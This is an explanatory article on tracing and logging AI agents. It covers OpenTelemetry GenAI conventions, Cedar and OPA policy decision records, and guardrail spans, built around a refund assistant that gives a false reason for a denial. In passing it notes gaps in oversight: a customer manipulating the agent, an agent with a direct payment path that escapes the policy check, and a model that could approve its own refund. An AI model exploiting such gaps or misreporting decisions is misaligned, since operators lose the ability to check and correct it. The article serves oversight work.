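# Tracing AI decision systems: what the records of policy and model decisions show and what they leave out

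## What is a trace, and what can it record in an AI system that makes decisions?

A trace records each step that software took to handle one request, when the step began and ended, and which earlier step triggered it. Engineers first built tracing to find slow or faulty parts of large websites, where a single search or purchase can involve hundreds of programs. They now also use it on software that makes decisions using a language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Such software answers customers, sorts expense claims and pays refunds. When one of its decisions looks wrong, the trace is an obvious place to start investigating.

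How much a trace can explain about a decision depends on how the decision was made. Some steps follow written rules. For example, a program compares an amount with a limit and returns yes or no, and anyone who has the rule and the amount can repeat the comparison. In other steps, a model produces a sentence, and no written rule connects its input to its output. A trace explains the rule-based steps better, but it records both kinds in the same format, so readers can easily assume it explains them equally well.

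### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself, usually as logs, metrics or traces. A log is a message with a time attached, such as a line noting that a program received a refund request at 14:02. A metric is a number that sums up a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the past hour, so it doesn't show what happened to an individual customer. OpenTelemetry is the open-source project whose formats have become the common standard for telemetry. Its introductory *Observability primer* explains that logs alone are not enough because they are not necessarily tied to a particular user's request and usually lack context, such as where in the system a call came from. If two hundred customers write to a shop in the same minute, their log lines are mixed together in the file.

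A trace records the path of one request through every program that worked on it. Logs are still useful alongside traces. OpenTelemetry's libraries can write the trace's identifier into each log line, so an engineer who has found the right trace can also find its log messages.

### Spans and the links between them

A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one timed step. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its trace. Most spans also include the identifier of a parent, the span under which the step took place. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives an example with three spans that share one trace identifier. The "hello" span has no parent, so it is the root span, which covers the request from beginning to end. The other two, "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations", each have the identifier of "hello" in their parent field. A viewing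 tool can rebuild the tree of spans from these fields alone. It usually shows the tree as horizontal bars, with time running from left to right and children beneath their parent.

Programmers can attach further facts to a span. Attributes are named values, such as an order number or the name of a model. A span event is a timestamped note about something that happens at one moment during a longer step. A span link connects spans in different traces. For example, if a supervisor approves a refund the next morning, the approval starts a new trace, and a link can connect it to the trace of the customer's request.

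Each span also has a status of Unset, Error or Ok, with Unset as the default. According to OpenTelemetry, Unset means that the step finished without an error. Dynatrace's *OpenTelemetry series*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, takes Unset to mean only that nobody recorded an outcome. On either reading, the status concerns whether the step ran properly, and a step can run properly and still produce a wrong answer.

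The spans of one trace often come from different programs on different machines, so each program needs to receive the identifier of the trace it is working on. Engineers call passing this information between programs context propagation. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes how it works when service A calls service B. A sends its trace identifier and span identifier with the call, and B creates a new span with the same trace identifier and records A's span as the parent. B does the same when it calls service C. On the web, the identifiers travel in a header, a line of metadata sent with the request. The standard header contains a version number, the trace identifier, the parent span's identifier and some flags.

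If one program fails to pass the header on, the chain breaks. In April 2026, developers at the software company Red Hat described running into this problem when they traced an AI agent for IT support. The server that ran their language model did not automatically forward the header to the servers that ran the agent's tools, so the developers had to insert it themselves. Without it, the tool servers would still have produced spans, but nothing would have connected those spans to the request that caused them.

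Much of this design comes from Dapper, a tracing system that Google had run for over two years when Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues described it in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (2010). A single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each run by a different team, and an engineer who saw only the total delay could not tell which service was at fault. Sigelman and colleagues reported that even experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong. Earlier research systems such as Magpie and X-Trace had tagged each record with an identifier for the original request. Dapper's designers put the instrumentation, the code that creates spans, in a few libraries that nearly all Google programs shared, so most programmers never had to think about it. Outside Google, two open projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, tried to set a common standard.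 In 2019 they merged to form OpenTelemetry, which defines how programs produce and send telemetry and leaves storage and display to other tools. In May 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use. *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (CNCF, 2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies.

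When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a web-search cluster, the average response time rose by 16.3 percent. At rates below one request in sixteen, the slowdown was within measurement error. Dapper's first production version therefore kept about one trace in 1,024. This was enough for a very busy service, where any pattern worth noticing would occur thousands of times.

Engineers call this practice sampling, and OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two ways of doing it. Head sampling decides as early as possible whether to keep a trace, often from the trace identifier alone. This takes few resources but cannot take into account how the request ends. Tail sampling waits until most or all of the spans have arrived, so it can keep every trace with an error or a long delay, but it has to hold a lot of data in the meantime. The guide suggests that systems may do better not to sample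 at all if they have little traffic or if regulations forbid dropping data. Sampling also calls for caution when decisions concern individual people, because a customer who disputes a refusal needs the trace of her own request, which a representative sample may not contain.

### The parts of a system that decides

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant is built around a language model, which receives a prompt and writes an output. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and anything else the surrounding software adds. It must also include the facts of the order, so a retrieval step searches the shop's records and documents and copies the relevant passages into the prompt.

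The model also can't move money by itself. It can only write a tool call, which is a request that the surrounding software run a particular function, in this case one that pays a refund. Engineers call a program an agent when the model in it chooses the next step, including which tools to call. A policy engine sits between the shop's model and its payment function. It is software that evaluates written rules and returns allow or deny. Guardrails check the text going into and out of the model, for instance for abuse or credit card numbers. Some guardrails are fixed rules and others are models themselves. An ordinary policy engine always returns the same answer given the same rules and facts, but a guardrail that relies on a model may not, and this affects how far its recorded verdict can be relied on.

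The agent's path through these parts can also change from one run to the next. Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025), in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation*, stress that agents often produce different outcomes from identical inputs, so a developer learns little from one run about what the program will do in the next. In a conventional web service, an engineer can largely work out from the code which program calls which. When a model picks the steps, the code shows only which steps are possible, and the engineer needs a record of the run to know which ones the agent took. Moshkovich and Zeltyn therefore want traces to cover model calls, tool use, database searches and human input, as well as the guardrails that influence behaviour.

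No naming scheme for such traces had been widely adopted when they wrote. Cloudflare's product documentation (*Tracing*) and Dynatrace now describe much the same structure, in which one span covers the agent's whole turn and the model calls and tool runs are nested beneath it. Cloudflare also nests approval requests there. Model providers have begun to supply spans from their side too. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added trace export in OpenTelemetry's format to its Claude developer platform in October 2026, as a public beta.

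Dapper, Google's early tracing system, stored the name of each function that one program called in another. For privacy and security, it left out the data passed between them unless a programmer chose to add it. But an agent's behaviour depends heavily on that data. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and repair agent systems, counts the inputs and outputs of each step as essential, because models generate much of this text afresh and it may vary between runs. A trace that lists only the names and times of the steps is safer to store, but it omits the text that a customer might complain about.

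### A refund request, step by step

A customer now asks the shop's assistant for a refund of 640 dollars. Under the shop's rules the assistant may pay at most 500 dollars without approval. The request takes 3.2 seconds and leaves a trace with a root span and six children:

| Span | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request (root) | 3.2 s | The customer receives a reply |
| Input guardrail | 0.1 s | The message passes |
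| Retrieval | 0.2 s | Passages for the prompt |
| First model call | 1.4 s | The model proposes a refund of 640 dollars |
| Policy check | 0.01 s | Deny |
| Second model call | 1.3 s | The model writes the reply |
| Output guardrail | 0.1 s | The reply passes |

The six child spans run one after another and add up to 3.11 seconds. The assistant's own code between the steps, for which nobody created spans, took the remaining 0.09 seconds. An engineer looking for delays would look first at the two model calls, which take 2.7 of the 3.2 seconds. The step that stopped the refund took 0.01 seconds. The payment function has no span because the software never ran it.

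The assistant wrongly tells the customer that the return window has closed. The refund actually failed because the amount was over the limit and nobody had approved it. No span has an error status, because the policy engine correctly denied the payment, both model calls returned text, and the output guardrail checks only for abuse and card numbers. The customer could have asked for approval but may now give up.

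### Three questions about one reply

Someone at the shop who opens this trace may want to know what happened, which rule determined the outcome, or why the model wrote what it did. The trace directly shows what happened, including the order and duration of the steps and the fact that the model proposed the full 640 dollars before the policy engine rejected it.

A trace can also show which rule determined the outcome, if the policy span records the rule along with the verdict. In this case, the limit was 500 dollars, the request was for 640, and no approval existed. A sceptical colleague can apply the same rule to the same facts and reach the same denial without trusting the assistant's account. The reply's mention of a return window did not affect the denial, because the policy engine had already made the decision when the model wrote the reply.

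Explaining why the model gave the wrong reason is harder. OpenTelemetry says that observability, the practice of studying a system through its telemetry, helps answer questions such as "Why is this happening?" The claim is fair for ordinary faults. Wang and colleagues print the logs of a refund system in which one agent checks eligibility and another calls the payment service. The first agent returned a field named "reason" where the next step expected "refund reason code". About a third of a second later, the payment service rejected the request because that code was missing. The log lines include a trace identifier, the error identifies the missing field, and an engineer can look up the payment service's fixed requirement. The engineer can then tell why the payment failed, though not necessarily why the first agent used the wrong field name.

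Wang and colleagues compare this with an expenses agent that reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks it against policy and submits it for payment. The agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The policy check doesn't catch the error, because it applies a rule to a label that is already wrong, and the company reimburses the tour. Every span completes successfully. Wang and colleagues write that the trace captures the path of calls between the services but not the "semantic decision path" behind the wrong classification.

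The refund case leaves its third question open in the same way. Retrieval may have returned a passage about return windows, which the model then used. The policy engine may have returned only "deny", and the model may have added a common reason for refusing a refund. Or the model may have had the correct reason in its prompt and written something else. All of these would produce the same seven spans, with the same parents and similar durations. If the shop had also stored the prompts, an engineer could rule out some of these explanations, since a passage missing from the prompt cannot have misled the model. But even if the passage was there, it might not have affected the answer. With the spans alone, the shop can correct its message to the customer and pass the refund to someone authorized to approve it, but it cannot yet tell whether to fix its documents, the wording of its denials or its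 choice of model.

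## What does a trace record about each model call?

Programmers can put any attributes they like on a span, so two programmers may record the same model call in ways that tools can't match up. If one stores the model's name as "model" and the other as "llm_name", a search for "model" misses everything the second programmer recorded. OpenTelemetry addresses this with semantic conventions, which are agreed names and meanings for spans and attributes. Its older conventions cover areas such as web requests and databases. They don't define names for a prompt or for a count of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that providers usually charge for.

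Makers of tracing tools at first invented their own names to fill the gap. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lists OpenLLMetry, OpenInference and Langtrace as examples in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. In April 2024 OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI. The group began with calls to models and later took on agents, tools and the text of prompts, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from the database company Greptime. Many developers install a library that writes the spans for model calls, so what an investigator later finds depends on the conventions and on how closely the library follows them.

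### Required, recommended and opt-in attributes

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an inference span for each call to a model, and other spans for retrieval and for running a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and invoking an agent. Every attribute has a requirement level. Instrumentation must always set required attributes, and it must set conditionally required ones when a stated condition holds, for example when the request includes a seed. It should normally set recommended attributes, and it sets opt-in attributes only if the developer asks for them.

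An inference span is always required to record only the kind of operation, such as "chat", and the provider. It must also record the name of the requested model if that is available. Most details an engineer would want for debugging are only recommended, including the temperature, the model that answered, the reason it stopped and the token counts. The prompt, the output, the system instructions and the tool definitions are opt-in.

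On a retrieval span, the search query and the list of documents found are also opt-in. Even with both turned on, the trace may not include the documents' text, because each entry in the list needs only an identifier and a relevance score. In the refund case, the shop could use the identifier to learn that the search had returned a passage about return windows, but only if it could still find the passage as it was worded on the day of the search.

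A tool span should hold the tool's name and, if available, its description, its type and an identifier for the call. The arguments and result are recorded only if someone opts in. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Greptime describes separate conventions for MCP, which put one span on the agent's side and another on the tool server's side, linked by context propagation. If the agent's side already has a tool span, the MCP instrumentation adds its details to that span instead of creating a duplicate.

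An agent span contains the agent's name, identifier and version when available. If the refund assistant followed the conventions, its root span would be named "invoke_agent refund-assistant". The trace would have a retrieval span and two spans whose names start with "chat" under that root, but no tool span. The conventions list no operation for a guardrail or a policy check, so the shop would have to design those spans itself.

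OpenTelemetry also recommends setting the operation, provider, requested model and server address on the span when it starts, so that head sampling can take them into account. A team could then keep every call to a particular model.

### The second model call without its text

The false sentence about the return window came from the assistant's second model call. With default settings, a library that records all the recommended attributes would produce a span like the one below. The provider and model names are invented.

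| Attribute | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | chat |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | example_ai |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally required | example-large |
| `gen_ai.request.seed` | Conditionally required | 7 |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | example-large-2026-08-14 |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Recommended | 0.2 |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended | stop |
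| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Recommended | 2,260 |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended | 120 |

The requested and responding models often differ because customers ask for a model by a general name, which the provider directs to a dated version. If the shop began receiving complaints in mid-August, these two attributes would show whether the version had changed around then. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The seed is a starting number for those random choices, and reusing it makes the same answer more likely but does not guarantee it.

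The finish reason "stop" means that the model finished its reply. If it had reached a token limit, the value would be "length", and an engineer might suspect that the reply was cut off before a correction. The first model call would have the finish reason "tool_calls", because the model stopped to request a refund. If no tool span follows that call, an investigator can infer that the software either refused to run the tool or failed to record it. The first call's span would not show the 640 dollars, because a tool call's arguments are part of the model's output, which the span omits. The shop could read the amount in this trace only if the policy check had recorded it.

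Token counts help explain the bill and any delays. They also give a rough idea of what went into the prompt, because a count far above the usual one suggests that the software added something. This sign is weak here, since a hundred-token passage about returns would hardly stand out among 2,260 tokens. The input count should include tokens served from the provider's cache, a store of prompt text it has already processed, so that a repeated prompt does not look shorter than it was.

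The investigator can't tell from these attributes whether the prompt contained the passage about returns, or whether the policy engine's reason reached the model. The span doesn't contain the false sentence either, so the shop would know about it only from the customer's complaint or a separate record of the chat.

### The same call with its text

Suppose now that the shop had turned on content capture, the recording of text as well as facts about it. The span would have the nine attributes above and up to four more:

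| Attribute | What it contains in the refund case |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The shop's standing instructions, which do not mention the 500-dollar limit |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The customer's message, an order record with a delivery date nine days earlier, a passage about the 30-day return window, the proposed refund of 640 dollars and the result "deny" |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The reply, with the false statement that the return window has closed |
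| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The refund function's name, description and parameters, with no mention of return windows or limits |

The investigator can now read the false sentence and see that it contradicts the order record in the same prompt. The prompt didn't include the correct reason for the denial, so the model can't have been given that reason and misreported it. Two possible causes remain, the passage about returns and the bare "deny". The text doesn't show which one led to the false sentence, and both may have contributed. The shop can still include the reason with each denial, so that the model at least has a correct one to repeat.

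Each message in the span has a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and is made up of parts, which can be text, a tool call or a tool's response. The messages must appear in the order the model received them. The instructions attribute is used only when the program sends instructions separately from the conversation. Some programs put them in the first message, so an empty attribute does not mean that the model had no instructions. Tool definitions are also part of what the model reads, so a careless description of the refund function could have introduced the error, just as a retrieved passage could.

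### Three patterns for prompts and outputs

Older editions of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and outputs by default, as long as developers could turn the capture off. They noted that users may type personal information that they do not want in a telemetry store, and that programming languages and telemetry systems have practical size limits. Under the later text, instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless a developer opts in. OpenTelemetry's reasons are the cost of storage, legal requirements and the need for different access rules for operational data and users' data.

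Tool definitions are not recorded by default because they can be very long. The more recent wording in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's register of attribute names, advises only against recording the optional parts of the definitions by default.

By default, telemetry from Microsoft's coding assistant Copilot includes model names, token counts and durations but no prompts or tool arguments, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough published in May 2026. One setting adds the full prompts, system instructions, tool definitions, and tool arguments and results.

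A developer who follows the conventions can record no text, put the text on the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. The default is to record no text, which gives the shop the first of the two tables above.

Putting the text on the span is easiest for an investigator, who finds the prompt next to the timings and token counts. OpenTelemetry considers this best suited to testing, or to systems whose telemetry store already meets applicable privacy rules. Greptime adds that anyone with access to the traces can then read the text. A long prompt may also exceed the storage system's limit for one attribute, and instrumentation may include an option to shorten messages to fit. If the passage about returns is missing from a shortened prompt, the model may still have read it.

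OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of model calls outside the trace for live systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data. The developer supplies a hook, a function that the instrumentation calls with the instructions, inputs, outputs and span. The hook uploads the text to a separate store and writes a reference to it on the span. Readers with permission for that store can follow the reference. OpenTelemetry publishes a Python package that defines such a hook and has built-in support for uploading. Greptime, which sells a database that could serve as the store, claims that most teams in production end up with this arrangement, but gives no figures.

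Several features of the hook affect what an investigator can conclude:

- It should run whether or not sampling keeps the trace. A shop that keeps one trace in a hundred might therefore store every prompt, and most of the prompts would have no trace to go with them.
- It can change the text, for example by removing card numbers. If the instrumentation also writes the messages to the span, it should write the changed version, so the record may differ from what the model read.
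- The conventions did not yet define a common way to write the reference. In the text of April 2026, that part was still a to-do note.

The outside store can also have its own deletion schedule. If the shop deletes prompts after thirty days but keeps traces for a year, most of its traces will refer to prompts that have been deleted.

### What the conventions leave to the builder and the provider

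Most prompts start from a template, a fixed text with blanks that the software fills in for each request. The register has an attribute for a prompt's name but none for its version. If someone at the shop rewrites the template on Tuesday, the spans from Monday and Wednesday will look alike unless the shop also captures the prompt text. The shop can add its own attribute for the template version or give the agent a new version number each time the template changes.

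A retrieval span can identify a passage, but it has no dedicated attribute for the passage's version, and the shop may since have rewritten the text under the same identifier. Only the input messages show which of the retrieved passages the software copied into the prompt. Automatic instrumentation can also miss conversation identifiers and tools that the developers' own code runs, so developers who manage their own conversation history may have to attach the identifiers and write the tool spans themselves.

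The inference span also leaves out what happens on the provider's side. The shop's software writes the span, so it can contain only what the shop sent, what came back and any assumptions built into the instrumentation. The provider's name may be one of those assumptions. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and instrumentation made for OpenAI's software may record "openai" when another company's model produced the response. OpenTelemetry describes the recorded name as the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and suggests checking it against the model names and the server address.

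The name of the responding model normally comes from the provider, and the shop cannot independently confirm it. A provider may also change the software that runs a model without changing the model's name. OpenAI has returned a code called a system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration behind a response, and OpenTelemetry has an attribute for it. The shop can tell from a new fingerprint that the configuration changed, but not how. The register has no attribute for instructions or filters that the provider adds, so a trace that follows the conventions can still omit part of what shaped the answer.

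Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and some providers withhold all or part of it from their customers. Under the conventions, a trace records the number of reasoning tokens and includes them in the output total. If 80 of the 120 output tokens in the refund case were reasoning, the investigator would know that two-thirds of what the model wrote never reached the customer, but not what it contained. The message format can also hold the reasoning text, but only if the provider returns it.

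### Names that are still changing

CNCF declared the OpenTelemetry project as a whole ready for production in May 2026, but its conventions for generative AI were still marked "Development", which means that their names and structure may change. They have already changed a good deal, and Greptime describes version 1.37 as the turning point. Earlier versions created a separate event for each message, so long conversations produced too many events for engineers to search easily. Version 1.37 gathered the text into the attributes for instructions, inputs and outputs. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span, and 1.41 the count of reasoning tokens.

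In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions from its main collection into their own repository so that they could develop on a separate schedule. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August, although it had added operations for an agent's planning and use of memory. Developers therefore have no version number to cite for the newest conventions, and two libraries described as following them may be based on text from different months.

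When OpenTelemetry renames an attribute, the traces a shop has already stored keep the old name. The attribute `gen_ai.system` has become `gen_ai.provider.name`, and `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` has become `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. OpenTelemetry also removed `gen_ai.prompt`, which held the prompt's text, without naming a direct replacement. Someone who opens a single old span will probably understand it, but searches across many spans are more likely to go wrong. If the shop counts last year's refund replies from one provider and searches only for the new name, it will miss the replies from before the switch. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. A rule that deletes or masks customers' text could also miss older prompts without an error if it looks only for `gen_ai.input.messages`, because those prompts are in `gen_ai.prompt`.

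Old and new names can also appear in the same trace. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, instrumentation that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names until a developer switches it to the new ones. When Groves compared the available libraries in May 2026, even OpenTelemetry's own Python instrumentation still produced names derived from version 1.28 by default. He ranked the libraries by his own judgement and works for a company whose product reads their output, but several of the faults he lists are specific enough to check. Spring AI, a Java framework, stored every value as text, so a tool had to convert "2260" to a number before it could add up token counts. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span, so a search for tool spans would miss them.

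Some tools translate the names in a trace when they receive it. Groves found that adapters for Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own. Arize, which sells a monitoring platform, states in its documentation that the platform adds its own names and leaves the original ones on the span. Keeping the originals is safer for a record that someone may need years later, because mistakes in translation can still be corrected.

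Developers can check their spans with OpenTelemetry's tool Weaver, which compares the telemetry a program produces with the definitions in the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents inspect a framework, write instrumentation for it and test the result with Weaver, while engineers review the plan and the code. The project tried this because instrumenting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, and someone then has to maintain the instrumentation as the framework changes. Weaver's check can catch a token count recorded under the wrong name or in the wrong format, but not an incorrect count that is named and formatted correctly.

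## How does a trace record a policy decision?

The policy span in the shop's trace has the verdict "deny". The conventions described so far do not specify what else belongs on the span, which depends on the software that made the decision. A policy engine may keep its own log, which an engineer then has to join to the trace. Guardrails from several makers write spans directly, but each maker uses different fields.

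### From the proposed refund to the record

After the first model call, the 640-dollar refund is only a requested tool call. The agent's software sends the request to a gateway, a program through which the agent reaches its tools. The gateway holds the request and passes the facts to the policy engine, which evaluates the shop's rules, returns "deny" and writes a record of its decision. The gateway enforces the denial by not forwarding the request to the payment function. It also returns the denial to the agent's software, which adds it to the prompt for the second model call.

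AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this arrangement in AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running agents. The engine evaluates each request at the gateway, outside the agent's own code. AWS argues that the rules therefore apply however developers built the agent, and that someone who manipulates the agent is less likely to get around them. If a customer talks the model into proposing a payment of 5,000 dollars, the engine still compares that amount with the 500 dollar limit. The protection covers only requests through the gateway. If the developers had also given the agent a direct connection to the payment function, it could pay without any check, and the trace would have no policy span for that payment.

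Evaluating a request and enforcing the result are separate steps, so a full record covers both. In the refund case, the missing tool span did not establish whether the software had refused to run the refund function. The recorded denial makes a refusal much more likely. A gateway record of what happened after the denial would show whether the software refused.

### The refund rule in Cedar

AgentCore evaluates policies in Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. The shop could write its refund rule as two Cedar policies:

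```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.approved };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. Any principal may ask the shop's gateway to pay a refund, unless the amount is above 500 dollars and nobody has approved it. The amount comes from the tool call that the model wrote. The approval must come from another source, because a model that filled in both fields could approve its own refund. The gateway looks up the order in a list of approvals and adds the result to the request.

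AgentCore combines policies by two principles, which AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* calls "default-deny" and "forbid-wins". The engine allows a request only if some policy permits it, and a single matching forbid policy denies the request however many permits match. The shop's two policies give these results:

| Request | Permit matches | Forbid matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 400 dollars | Yes | No | Allow |
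| Refund of 640 dollars, no approval | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Refund of 640 dollars, approved | Yes | No | Allow |
| Deletion of a customer's account | No | No | Deny |

Because a forbid always overrides a permit, the order of the policies makes no difference, and a new permit can't weaken an existing limit. If the marketing team adds a permit for all refunds during a sale, the 500-dollar limit still applies, even if nobody in marketing has read it. If permits could override forbids, whoever set the limit would have to check every later permit for an accidental exception.

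How the shop writes its limit also affects what a record can show. When the engine denies the 640-dollar refund, the record can identify the forbid policy that matched. When it denies the request to delete an account, the record can't identify a policy because none matched. The shop could have replaced its two policies with a single permit for refunds that are either approved or no larger than 500 dollars. All four results would stay the same, but the engine would deny the 640-dollar refund by default, and the record could no longer show that the limit was the reason. This is a good reason to write limits as forbid policies.

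A denial by default can also come from a mistake. If someone renames the refund function and forgets to update the permit, the engine will deny every refund. Kube Agentic Networking is a project on agents' network traffic in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. Its proposal *0033 Observability* recommends a separate span for denials by default. The span has the rule name "default-deny" and marks the rule as implicit, to distinguish it from any rule a developer wrote with the same name. Without this span, the trace would show only that the authorization step as a whole ended in a denial.

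AWS also lets developers describe a rule in plain English and have software translate it into Cedar. Automated checks then look for policies that allow too much, allow too little or contain conditions that nothing can satisfy. These checks would probably miss an error such as a manager typing 600 dollars instead of 500. The engine evaluates the Cedar text, so an investigator needs that version first and can use the English description as evidence of what somebody intended.

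### The fields of a decision log

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists every field in the records of another policy engine, usually known as OPA, which has its own rule language. Decision logging is optional, and each entry describes one decision. If the shop had translated its refund rule for OPA, the main fields for the denied refund could look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Entry for the denied refund |
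|---|---|
| `decision_id` | d-20931 |
| `trace_id` | The identifier that all seven spans share |
| `span_id` | The identifier of the policy span |
| `path` | shop/refunds/decision |
| `bundles` | refunds, revision 118 |
| `input` | Amount 640, approved false, order number |
| `result` | deny |
| `ids` | refund-over-limit |
| `erased` | /input/email |
| `timestamp` | The time of the decision |

The path identifies the policy that the gateway queried. A bundle is a package of policy files, and its revision identifies the version that OPA used. The `ids` field lists rules that OPA evaluated successfully, if the developers gave those rules identifiers.

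In the refund case, this field contains the reason that was missing from the captured prompt. The shop's systems therefore had the true explanation when the assistant gave the customer a false one.

An engineer can start from either the log or the trace and find the matching record in the other. When decision logging is on, OPA returns the decision's identifier with its answer, and the gateway can store that identifier as an attribute on the policy span. If the gateway passed the trace and span identifiers to OPA with its request, the engineer can use them to find the span from the log. The log goes to a separate server, so the shop may still have the decision after sampling has discarded the trace. The shop would then know which rule stopped the refund but not what the assistant told the customer.

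OPA can remove or overwrite sensitive values before it sends an entry. It lists removed fields under `erased` and overwritten ones under `masked`, so a reader can tell that the email address was in the original input and that someone chose not to keep it. A field listed under `masked` may not have been in the original input, because a masking rule can also insert a value where there was none. Masking can affect only the input, the result and stored answers from functions that the policy called, so the decision's identifier, time and policy revision stay as they were.

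### Repeating the decision later

Repeating a decision requires the same rules, the same input and the same responses from any outside source the rules used. The revision number identifies the rules, but the shop can only rerun them if it kept the old bundle. The log contains the input, but masking may have removed a value that the rule depends on. If the shop had removed the amount, for example, nobody could confirm from the log entry that it was above 500 dollars.

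Decisions that depend on outside sources are harder to reproduce. Suppose a rule queries an approvals service over the network to check whether a manager has approved the order. The service may return "no" at 14:02 and "yes" the next morning, and repeating the evaluation at that point would allow the refund. OPA's `nd_builtin_cache` field can record the inputs and outputs of functions whose results can change, so an investigator can repeat the decision with the 14:02 response. But these responses can be very long, and OPA drops the field when it would push an entry over the upload size limit. OPA still uploads the rest of the entry, including the verdict, which the shop may be unable to reproduce.

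Developers can also tell OPA not to log certain decisions. One example in the documentation drops the log entry for every request that a particular rule allowed. This saves space, but a shop that logs only denials can't show whether it allowed a similar refund for somebody else. OPA can limit how many decisions it logs per second and drop the entries above that limit. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that OPA made no decision.

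### How guardrails record their verdicts

The shop's guardrails, which check text, leave less uniform records than its policy engine, which checks payments. OpenTelemetry's register of attributes lists no operation for a guardrail, so developers may choose their own name for it. The register does have attributes for an evaluation's score and explanation, but its examples cover the quality of a response, such as its relevance, rather than whether a check stopped it.

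NVIDIA's *Span Reference* covers NeMo Guardrails, a software library that runs checks, which NVIDIA calls "rails". The library has two engines, LLMRails and the newer, optional IORails, and both write one span for each rail that runs. Any model call the rail makes appears beneath that span. If a rail uses a second model to check whether a message is safe, the trace also contains that model's name and token counts.

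Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans* describes a service that screens the text going into and out of models. Its main span, `apply_guardrail`, can have one child span for the request and another for the response. The verdict on a child span can be "modify", which means Model Armor redacted sensitive data from the text. If a model then receives the redacted text, its input differs from what the customer typed.

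Microsoft recommends placing a guardrail span under the operation it protects, so that an engineer can see which model or tool call was checked. One span can hold several findings, each recorded as a separate event. In Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, every finding has a risk category and a severity, and may also have a numerical score and details of the policy that produced it.

| | NVIDIA (IORails) | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
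|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A stop mark, only if the rail blocks | A decision, including "modify" | A decision, such as allow or deny |
| Reason | Only for a block, with content capture on | Readable text | Optional readable text |
| Policy | Name of the rail | Identifier and name of the template | Optional identifier, name and version |
| Score | No attribute | No attribute | Optional |
| Text checked | Opt-in | No attribute | Opt-in |

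Only Microsoft's format has a place for the policy's version. With the other two, the shop would need its own history of changes to find out which settings applied on the day of a complaint. Google Cloud also warns that its attribute names may change.

### Verdicts that are easy to misread

A search for errors won't find the denied refund, and it can miss every blocked message too. Mend, which sells security software, marks a guardrail span as an error only if the guardrail itself crashed. Model Armor writes a span with an error when it receives a type of content it doesn't support. In both cases the error suggests that a check did not happen, which may be more urgent than a block.

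Missing attributes can also mislead. IORails sets `rail.stop` to true when a rail blocks a request and otherwise leaves the attribute out. A search for rails where the value is false will therefore find nothing, even if a thousand messages passed. To find the rails that let messages through, an engineer has to look for rail spans that lack the attribute and exclude those with an error, since a crashed rail may not have reached a decision. With content capture off, the engineer can see that a rail blocked a message but not why.

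IORails can run the main model at the same time as the input checks. If the model finishes before a check blocks the request, the trace contains a complete model call whose answer the customer never received. Two attributes on the request span record whether the model or the checks finished first and whether the checks rejected the request. If content capture is on, the request span holds the refusal the customer saw, and the model call's span holds the discarded answer.

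Microsoft's sample code has a different risk. It opens the guardrail span with the verdict "allow", runs the check and then changes the verdict to "deny". If the program failed before that change, the span could still show "allow" even though no check had passed. Opening the span with "deny" would be safer, because an interrupted check would not look like an approval.

### Policies that only observe

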